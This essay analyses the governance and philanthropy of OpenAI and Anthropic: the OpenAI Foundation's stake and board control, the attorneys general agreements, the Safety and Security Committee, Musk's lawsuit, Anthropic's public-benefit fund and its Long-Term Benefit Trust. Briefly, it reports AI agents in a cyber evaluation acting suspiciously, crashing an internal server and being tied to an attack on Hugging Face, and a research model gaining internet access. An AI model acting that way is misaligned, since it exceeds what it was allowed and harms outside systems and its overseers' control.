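The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps and gave the renamed OpenAI Foundation 26% of the company, plus a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Whether the public gained or lost depends on how well OpenAI does. If C is the most that investors and employees could have collected under their caps, and V is the total value to be shared out, the old design left the nonprofit V − C, or nothing if V was below C. The new design gives it 0.26V, leaving aside the warrant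 and any later dilution. The old design was therefore worth more to the nonprofit only if V exceeds about 1.35 times C.

If C was $1 trillion and OpenAI's value came to $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have had $200 billion under the cap and would have $312 billion now. At $5 trillion, it would have had $4 trillion under the cap and would have $1.3 trillion now. So the Foundation gave up most of its claim on an extreme outcome, which OpenAI designed the cap for, in return for a larger share of ordinary success.

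### What the OpenAI Foundation has given

When the Foundation received its stake, it announced a $25 billion commitment to work on health and disease and on making society resilient to AI, but set no deadline. In December 2025 it awarded its first large round of grants, $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits, which could spend the money as they chose. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

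Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, puts the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which is 26% of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in October 2025. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the same percentage would be worth about $220 billion. Spending $1 billion a year would be less than 0.5% of that. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% a year, which would be $11 billion, but this rule doesn't cover public charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as one.

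The Foundation has decent reasons to start slowly. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and a new funder that tried to give away $11 billion in its first year would probably waste a lot of it. But the Foundation has no obligation to speed up later. Its directors decide when to give away the $25 billion and what to spend it on, and they also appoint the board of the company whose shares fund it.

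### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Rao (2026) reports in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that Anthropic announced its own fund a month before it listed, at a time of "increasingly negative public reactions" to AI. Anthropic (2026) later priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. At that price, 5% of the shares is worth $75 billion, about as much as the Gates Foundation's endowment.

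The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says it chose an LLC over a 501(c)(3), the usual form of an American charity, so that it can switch between kinds of giving. That flexibility is a real advantage because an LLC can pay whomever it likes, including a well-paid programmer who had lost her job to AI, a payment that a charity would struggle to justify. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose the same form in 2015 for much of their giving.

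An LLC is also not automatically subject to several safeguards that apply to charities. A charity has to publish a yearly return listing its grants and can never hand its assets back to the donor, and a state attorney general can sue if it misuses them. Anthropic said it would publish a public-benefit report and would disclose more about the fund's governance in the coming months, according to KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. Such a report is useful, but the company chooses what goes into it.

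Moving shares into a wholly owned subsidiary also doesn't give anyone anything yet. Until the fund sells the shares or passes them on, Anthropic in effect owns a piece of itself. In *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026), the finance professor Jay Ritter says that donations might come from selling shares or, eventually, from cash dividends. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is more secure in this respect because it belongs to a separate nonprofit.

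Stockholders had to approve the commitment. On November 22, three days after trading began, Pollard (2026) still wrote in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company "plans to dedicate" the shares. The timing of the vote matters because the founders received their controlling share only at the listing, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In an ordinary vote after the listing, they could approve the fund over the objections of every other stockholder, though anyone who bought shares in November could have read about the plan first.

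The announcement also left open who chooses the recipients. Pollard and Grantham-Philips listed this among the questions that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had resolved. Since Anthropic owns the fund outright, it makes the choice unless it gives that power to someone else.

One clear restriction is that none of the equity in the fund may go to lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. The company can still make political donations from its other money, as it did when it gave $40 million to Public First Action. The restriction also doesn't obviously rule out using the fund to pay for policy research.

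### Two ways to count the same promise

Anthropic's board may add 2% of the company's shares to the fund "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline". This wording has at least two meanings. Each increase might be measured from the value reached at the last one, which would put the thresholds at 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times the baseline, and so on. Or each increase might be half of the original baseline, which would put them at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times, and so on.

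If m is the company's value divided by the baseline, the number of steps is log(m)/log(1.5) with compounding steps and (m − 1)/0.5 with fixed ones, rounded down to a whole number. The fund's percentage is 5 plus twice the number of steps.

| Value relative to the baseline | Compounding steps | Steps counted on the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 + 2×2 = 9% | 5 + 2×4 = 13% |
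| 10 times | 15% | 41% |

The announcement doesn't make clear which is meant. Compounding seems more likely, because with fixed steps the fund would be owed more than 100% of the company once its value reached 25 times the baseline. A fixed schedule would need an upper limit, and the announcement doesn't mention one. The difference is large even if the company's value only triples. If it rose from a baseline of $1.5 trillion to $4.5 trillion, the gap between 9% and 13% would be $180 billion.

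Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline when it announced the fund. Earlier in 2026, investors had valued the company at close to $1 trillion. If that was the baseline, the company reached the first step on its first day of trading, when its value rose to $1.75 trillion and an extra 2% was worth $35 billion. If the baseline was the company's value at the offering price, it had not yet reached a step. The result also depends on whether "value" means the share price or the value of the whole company, since selling new shares raises the company's value without raising the share price. The offering and a private sale alongside it brought in nearly $120 billion (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

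These figures are the most that the schedule allows. Once stockholders approve it, Anthropic's promise is firm for 5%, but each addition is at the board's discretion, and a director can vote against one without breaking a promise. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's majority on the board makes approval more likely than at an ordinary company, but the cost of approval rises as the company grows. At $4.5 trillion, each step would transfer $90 billion from the other shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to bind themselves early so that nobody would have to make this decision when the money was already at stake.

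### The founders' pledge and the employees' match

Pollard estimates that the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity is worth $112 billion at the offering price, more than the fund. The founders would be giving up their own shares, whereas the fund's shares come at the expense of all the company's shareholders.

Employees also give. Olson reports that Anthropic matched early hires' donations three to one, so an employee who gave one share could direct four to charity. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the match appeared as a large non-cash expense in figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors.

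KSL reports that, in total, about 20% of Anthropic's shares would go to public purposes. At the offering price, the fund and the founders' pledge account for about 12.5%, and employees' donations and the match presumably make up most of the rest. This is far more than large companies normally give. But hundreds of people would control it separately, and many of them share a worldview. Olson notes that the founders and some employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to wherever it will do the most good.

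### Is a gift an exercise of public power?

The political theorist Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power and deserves scrutiny more than gratitude. A politician who spends money badly can lose an election, and a business that makes things nobody wants loses customers, but a foundation that funds useless projects can carry on for as long as its money lasts.

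Reich adds that the public pays for part of each gift. A founder who donates shares that cost her almost nothing avoids the 20% tax she would owe if she sold them. She can also deduct their full value from her taxable income, within yearly limits. The government can lose about half a dollar for every dollar she gives if she pays the top rates. Taxpayers therefore have some claim to a say in what the gift is for, though that claim is weaker if she would never have sold the shares.

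Americans once took this problem more seriously. When John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter his foundation in 1910, critics called it a threat to democracy. His side offered to let a group that included the president and the chief justice veto trustees, but Congress still refused. New York State chartered the foundation in 1913 without the veto. Anthropic's announcement described a fund that would be far larger but gave no public official any role.

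Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, makes an argument that doesn't depend on taxes. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), she says that even a generous and effective gift can damage equality between citizens. This happens when a donor settles something that people should decide together, or attaches conditions for the recipients' own good and so treats them as less able to run their lives.

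Addressing one of her two concerns can leave the other unresolved. If Anthropic's fund paid cash to translators who had lost work to AI, without requiring them to retrain, it would avoid paternalism. But the company would still have decided that translators qualify and illustrators don't, and the illustrators would have nobody to appeal to.

Donors' choices can be controversial, as Anthropic's critics in Washington quickly showed. Olson reports that after the fund's announcement, a former White House official circulated a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei wrote that an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Anyone who divides a health budget, including a government, has to make comparisons of this kind, even if they sound cold. Unlike a private donor, though, a health ministry can be made to defend its comparisons before a legislature.

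A gift can benefit people and also be an exercise of public power. How much power the giver exercises depends on the size of the gift, whether people can do without it, and how much the giver decides for them. A founder who buys malaria nets for a charity to hand out exercises little power. A company that pays the living costs of everyone in an occupation for years exercises much more, because it is running a welfare program.

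The philosopher Chiara Cordelli would go further and doubts that all such payments are gifts. She argues that people who have benefited from injustice owe repair to those it harmed, and that nobody may decide how to spend what belongs to someone else. Whether this covers AI companies depends on whether putting someone out of work wrongs them. Ordinary competition often puts people out of work, and few would say that every baker who wins customers owes compensation to the baker who lost them. The argument is stronger for a translator whose work helped train the model that replaced her.

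### Speed, experiment and private money

Defenders of private giving have good answers to some of these objections. A company with $75 billion and no legislature to persuade could start paying people sooner than the states started paying emergency benefits in the pandemic. But it would still have to find the right people, and the states hold most of the records of who has lost a job.

Reich himself defends foundations on the grounds that they can experiment. Politicians want results before the next election and companies want them before the next earnings report, so a foundation can try things that neither would risk. The public can then decide whether to adopt what works. Altman has already helped to pay for one such trial. OpenResearch, a nonprofit, gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with a group that received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues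 reported in 2024 that the recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group. Legislators can now use this result, even though it isn't the one an advocate of basic income would have wanted.

That defence applies much better to pilots than to permanent programs, because a pilot has an end date and a published result, and it leaves the larger decision to someone else. Reich's argument would fit Anthropic's fund well if the fund paid one region for three years and let outside economists study the effects, but poorly if the payments continued with no end date.

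The most important reply is that if Anthropic had not set aside the 5%, shareholders would have kept it and no legislature would have spent it. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment at a time when, in his view, some billionaires are playing down philanthropy. He also warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology barons, who assumed that success in business had made them wise about giving, and suggested backing effective existing nonprofits.

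The reply works as long as gifts add to taxes rather than replace them. Nothing in the fund's terms stops Congress from taxing Anthropic, and the company says voluntary action is no substitute for a government response. But a company that has given away $75 billion will find it easier to argue that it has already paid its share, whether or not anyone intended this. The effect on taxes would be hard to detect, since nobody can observe the tax Congress would otherwise have passed.

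A company could also give its wealth away without controlling how it is spent. The US Treasury accepts gifts, and if the company donated shares to it, Congress would decide how to spend the money. The founders might reasonably hesitate, because Congress could spend it on weapons or on tax cuts for wealthy people like themselves. A compromise would be to leave the decisions to an independent body with published rules, a right of appeal and members whom the company can't remove. Anthropic could still create one for its fund.

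## Who controls OpenAI's board

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It can earn money, but nobody may take the profits for themselves, and the law requires its directors to serve the purpose written in its charter. If a nonprofit controls a business, the people who choose the business's directors owe their loyalty to that purpose, not to investors. This arrangement is older than the AI industry; a foundation controls the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, for instance.

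OpenAI's founders announced in 2015 that they wanted to do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". When they added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, they left the nonprofit's board in charge of it. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

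OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors. This design insulated the board from investors, but no outside group elects its members. Among outsiders, state attorneys general, who supervise charities, have the clearest right to intervene.

### The dismissal that did not hold

The board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 had six members, including Altman himself and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four voted him out. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, had no vote.

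Few people disputed that the four directors had the legal power to fire Altman. They lost because OpenAI's employees could leave. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to go. Many of them had been about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the crisis put that sale at risk. If the directors had held out, they might have kept full control of OpenAI but lost nearly all its staff.

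In an open letter, the employees complained that the board had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This was arguably true, since a charity devoted to safe AGI has no duty to preserve a business. But destroying the company might have achieved nothing, because the same people could have continued the same research at Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them.

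The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair, and OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker notes. It found that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticized the directors for acting hastily, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

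Trust and safety are harder to separate than the summary suggests. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in a 2024 podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, answered that the review had found that safety was not the reason for the dismissal. Both could be right, because a board that doesn't trust what its chief executive tells it also can't tell whether the company's models are safe.

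### From losing control to keeping it

After the crisis, OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan on October 9, 2024, and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser.

Opposition grew in April 2025. Twelve former employees told a federal court that OpenAI's leaders had used the nonprofit's control to recruit staff and had described it as essential to the mission. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the group of "serious misconceptions". By then OpenAI had conceded the main point, when it announced in early May that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings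 completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits this change to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

The recapitalization in October 2025 gave the Foundation a 26% stake and left the rest to Microsoft, employees and other investors, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The Foundation also received Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint the company's directors.

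The Foundation's control of OpenAI comes from its Class N shares rather than its 26% stake, so it could sell all its ordinary stock and still choose the whole board. It would lose control by giving up the Class N shares, a decision that the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) leaves to the Foundation's own directors.

While the Foundation holds Class N stock, the company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create most new kinds of stock that carry a vote on directors. The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but doesn't describe its power to remove them that way. Someone else might therefore also be able to remove a director, although the Foundation would choose the replacement.

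### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general agreed not to object to this structure in return for about twenty commitments. Delaware's attorney general, who is elected by the voters of a state with about a million residents, represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. Jennings's office described OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

The table gives the main conditions. Its last column relies largely on a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. Staff of two advocacy groups wrote the review.

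| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them | In force |
| Directors' duties | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | In the company's charter; critics doubt that practice matches it |
| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the Foundation can require safety measures, up to halting a release | It has formally requested two delays |
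| Separate directors | The committee's chair stays off the company's board, as does one more Foundation director within a year | Met in September 2026 |
| Independence | Most of the company's directors are independent, in the board's own judgment | Altman is the only employee; critics question others' business ties |
| Resources | The company gives the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | The contract is not public |
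| Notice | California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of the state | No known case |
| Reporting | The company publishes a progress report every year; its senior staff and Foundation directors meet the California attorney general's office regularly | No report by September 2026; the meetings are private |

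The condition on directors' duties is the most unusual. OpenAI's directors must disregard stockholders' financial interests when making any decision on safety and security, whereas directors of other public benefit corporations balance profit against other interests. Not For Private Gain calls this condition the most important concession the attorneys general won.

How much this rule restricts the directors depends on what counts as a safety decision, and OpenAI has not published a definition. For example, if the directors treat a choice between two weeks of testing and six as a safety decision, they can't consider the revenue lost to a month's delay, but they can if they treat it as product scheduling. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, reads the scope broadly. He said in an interview published by Fortune (2025) that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues",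 which would include a chatbot that harms its users' mental health as well as a model that could help someone build a weapon.

The rule also restricts directors' reasons more than their decisions. A director who wants an early release can argue that humanity is better off if a careful company stays ahead of careless ones. She may sincerely believe this, and a court would struggle to establish that her motive was the share price.

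California can enforce the agreement. The memorandum is a contract that neither side can end alone, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the transactions that require notice. The notice gives the state three weeks to object or go to court before OpenAI makes a change that may be hard to reverse, though it does not give the state a veto. California meets regularly with OpenAI but still took the company to court in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face.

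This makes the attorneys general a forum in the full sense, because they can question OpenAI, judge its answers and seek penalties. The public sees very little of this supervision. Voters don't know what either side says in the meetings, so they can't easily judge how well an attorney general supervises OpenAI.

### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 board members also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year. Taylor chairs both boards, and Altman is a member of both. The Foundation would need six votes to replace the company's whole board by a simple majority, and at least four of those would have to come from directors voting to remove themselves.

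An advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on both boards hear everything the company's board hears. A separate Foundation board would depend on the company for its information, as the directors of 2023 did. But directors on both boards also spend much of their time on the company's growth, and then have to judge whether that growth endangers the mission. Ellen Aprill, a tax scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. She added that for directors with both roles, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

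Some directors have business interests of their own. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI, according to *Not For Private Gain*. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a court filing that puts Altman's stakes in companies that have dealt with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. It also notes that Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. A stake doesn't prove a deal was unfair, but a board should be able to examine such deals without its members judging their own.

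Even a Foundation director with no other role has a financial conflict of interest. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation's stake would lose about $20 billion, which the Foundation could have spent on curing diseases. The duty to put the mission first doesn't remove this conflict, because a director could reasonably think that curing diseases and halting the release both serve the mission.

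Kolter is one of the two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board. He may attend all the company's board meetings, and he receives everything its directors receive.

The other is Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He joined the Safety and Security Committee too, and is a nonvoting observer on the company's board. In its announcement, the Foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

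Christiano's appointment probably strengthens the committee more than any wording in the memorandum could, because he can assess technical evidence for himself. But he is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, and he will now recuse himself there from all matters concerning OpenAI and from every model evaluation. The government therefore loses some of his expertise. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies hire senior officials to influence regulation. That suspicion applies more to a lobbying job than to a seat on a committee that can stop OpenAI's products.

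### Who decides on a release

Most decisions about releasing a model are made without a vote of either board. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, employees in the Safety Advisory Group assess a model and recommend safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. In practice, Stokel-Walker explains, Altman or someone he designates makes the final choice unless the committee intervenes.

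The committee therefore has to know when to step in. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, noted that under the version of the framework then in force, the chief executive appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group, who had no protection against removal. The board relied on this group to learn about risks, so the directors might never hear of a danger that its members decided was not serious.

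Caputo's remedy borrows from agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve 14-year terms and can't be dismissed over a policy disagreement. He would have the board ratify appointments to the safety group, protect the group's members from removal, and pay for their work with money that does not depend on the company's growth. This would slow decisions, but it would address the weakness Toner described by giving directors a source of information that the chief executive does not control.

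OpenAI seems to have done little of this for the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. Taylor testified in May 2026 that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", which, taken literally, leaves the committee very little to do.

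### Has the committee used its power?

The committee already had the power to delay a release before the attorneys general became involved, as OpenAI (2025) reported in a February update on its safety commitments. The memorandum put that power into a contract with California and requires OpenAI to tell the state before materially changing it. It also specifies that the committee can act even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow a model's release.

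The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's sworn testimony in May 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions. He also said that nobody at the company had pushed back. He did not publicly say which models were delayed, for how long or at what cost.

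His account is encouraging, partly because delaying one model is much milder than dismissing a chief executive. A board that can only dismiss the chief executive will rarely do it, and employees may revolt when it does. Few engineers would resign over a three-week delay. But a company has little reason to resist a request that barely affects its business, so two requests that met no resistance can't show what would happen if the committee blocked OpenAI's most valuable model for six months.

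Several larger interruptions followed in 2026. In August, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's own framework required the slowdown. Later that month, OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

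There is no clear public evidence that the committee ordered any of these steps. It may have pressed managers in private, or they may have acted before it needed to, perhaps because they knew it could overrule them. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee influenced the decisions, so they can't credit it for them or conclude that it was idle.

The committee's power over releases was no help in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was not about to release anything. On June 27, according to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations three days later. The committee's contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security might have helped, but only if someone had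 told the committee what was happening. It is not publicly known whether anyone did. OpenAI later put the committee in charge of overseeing its investigation.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued over the restructuring. He argued that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back, with Microsoft's help. He asked the court to reverse the conversion and remove both men from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He sought damages that The Decoder (2026) put at $134 billion.

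According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that becoming a for-profit was the only way to raise enough money, and he denied that OpenAI had tried to "steal a charity". OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and accused him of trying to weaken a competitor to xAI, his own AI company.

On one day of the trial in May, the jury heard from a former safety employee, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, and David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits. All three suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Schizer said that judging the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important duties, and that dismissal is appropriate if the chief executive isn't advancing the mission. Musk's lawyer asked him to suppose that Altman had released a model without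 a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept that, Piedmont Exedra reported. He was giving an opinion on assumed facts, but his standard supports the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 if their account of Altman's conduct is accurate.

OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict on May 18. The Decoder notes that the verdict form covered only the time limits, so the jury did not decide the merits of his claims. Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit because it set a precedent "to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

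The verdict for OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit doesn't show that it kept its promises as a charity. An appeal on the time limits wouldn't settle that either, but if Musk won the appeal, his actual claims could go to trial. Until then, the only official judgment on the restructuring is the decision by two attorneys general not to object after negotiating its terms.

### What a stock listing would change

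OpenAI hopes to list its stock in 2027, but a listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. OpenAI can't sell the public new shares that carry a vote on directors unless the Foundation agrees in writing, so most buyers would have no say in who runs the company.

Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive. OpenAI does not have to give California 21 days' notice of a listing, but it does have to give that notice before changing the Class N rights to prepare for one. Delaware's condition is broader, requiring advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

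In its registration statement, OpenAI would have to describe its dealings with its directors, and it might have to publish the contract that defines the committee's powers. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinize Altman's business interests before a listing.

How a public listing would affect the pressures that defeated the board in 2023 is harder to predict. Employees who can sell their shares on any trading day would no longer depend on one planned sale, so they would have less reason to rally around a particular chief executive. But if the company halted a release, the share price would react within minutes, and every employee and director who owns stock would see how much money they had lost.

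## Who controls Anthropic's board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, and the Trust's members choose their own successors. OpenAI's nonprofit board and the boards of many charities and universities also choose their own members. Self-appointment suits a body that is supposed to resist pressure, because investors can't buy seats on it and politicians can't pack it. This matters more to Anthropic than to most companies after its fight with the Pentagon. But if the members come to think alike or lose sight of their purpose, voters and ordinary shareholders can't replace them.

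Anthropic's trustees control a single share with no economic rights, so delaying a lucrative model costs the Trust no money. This is one clear advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, whose stake in OpenAI loses value if the Foundation delays such a model.

### The case for trustees without a stake

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it explained that directors have an incentive to favor stockholders' financial interests because stockholders elect them, only stockholders can sue them, and companies often pay them in stock. Customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves to some extent by bargaining over prices and terms, but the general public has no contract with the company. The public bears externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory.

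Anthropic thought that AI might create larger externalities than anything before it, and that the law had not yet adapted. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors weigh harms to the public but gives them little incentive to do so. The company therefore wanted people with no financial stake in it to choose most of the directors.

Investors press for profit, but a company without that pressure would still need to make money because it has competitors, employees who own stock, and bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. The commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at that rate, so Anthropic has to grow very quickly whoever sits on its board. Some of its suppliers are also part-owners. Zinner reports that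 Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock at the time of the listing. A supplier with these ties has influence over Anthropic even if it never casts a vote.

The usual remedy for harm to outsiders is a law that makes the company pay for the harm or stop causing it. Without one, a factory with thoughtful directors may pollute less, but the people downstream still have no claim against it. Anthropic's answer is that such laws hardly exist yet for AI. That is a good reason to have the Trust in the meantime, but it becomes less persuasive as the laws are passed.

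Private arrangements might also delay those laws by making them look unnecessary. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, two Harvard law professors, warned of this for companies in general in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). Anthropic's support for binding rules counts against this worry in its case. Tallarita later discussed Anthropic's filing on a Lawfare podcast, Frazier's *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026).

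The premise that trustees without a financial stake will weigh the public's interests has the least evidence behind it. Someone with no financial reason to neglect the public doesn't necessarily have a reason to protect it, or the knowledge to do so. In a later study with Kobi Kastiel, Bebchuk and Tallarita examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms, in states whose laws let directors consider employees and communities. The directors bargained for shareholders, and often for executives, but got very little for anyone else. This weakens the case for public benefit corporations, where directors also have more freedom to consider other groups than incentive to do so. It is weaker evidence about the Trust, because directors often profit when their company is sold, and Anthropic's trustees have no stake to sell.

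Jesse Fried, also at Harvard Law School, fears the opposite, that guardians of a mission will pursue it at any cost to investors. He and Idan Reiter set out this risk in a paper described in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026). Their example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought it in 2000 but left an independent board in charge of its social mission. In 2021 the brand announced that it would stop selling in Israeli settlements. According to Fortune (2026), seven American states then withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, and its market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months. Fried complained that the board's members "couldn't easily be removed".

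Some of that fall probably had other causes, including Unilever's unpopular attempt to buy GSK's consumer business. Fried's objection is also weaker at Anthropic because anyone who bought its stock in November could read about the Trust first, though the public never had the chance to accept or refuse the Trust.

Anthropic's premises support letting people without a financial stake in the company choose most of its directors, but they don't justify having those people choose one another. A court or a public agency could appoint trustees who were just as disinterested. Anthropic could reply that public appointments would bring political pressure, which is true, but that is a separate argument from the one about investors.

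### How the Trust got its majority

Anthropic wrote an early version of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The Trust followed in 2023, with a new type of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust would at first choose one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust fills four of them. Anthropic said it was phasing in the Trust's power so that it could correct mistakes, and that it was not yet ready to present the design as a model for others.

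Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a yearlong search. Trustees serve one-year terms and vote on their successors. A company that picks the first members of a self-appointing body can shape it for a long time, though turnover has been quick. By October 2026 the only original trustee left was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Another of the original five, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

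Lichtenberg lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Unlike Christiano, none of the four became known through work in AI. The trustees mainly choose directors, so judgment about people may matter more than technical knowledge, but they also have to judge whether those directors are handling technical risks well.

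The Trust's formal powers are narrow. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), an analysis by the pseudonymous loops of the charter as it stood before the listing, reports that Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. A *Wall Street Journal* article, republished in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the Trust as able to block important decisions, but on loops's reading it could do so only through the directors it elects. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

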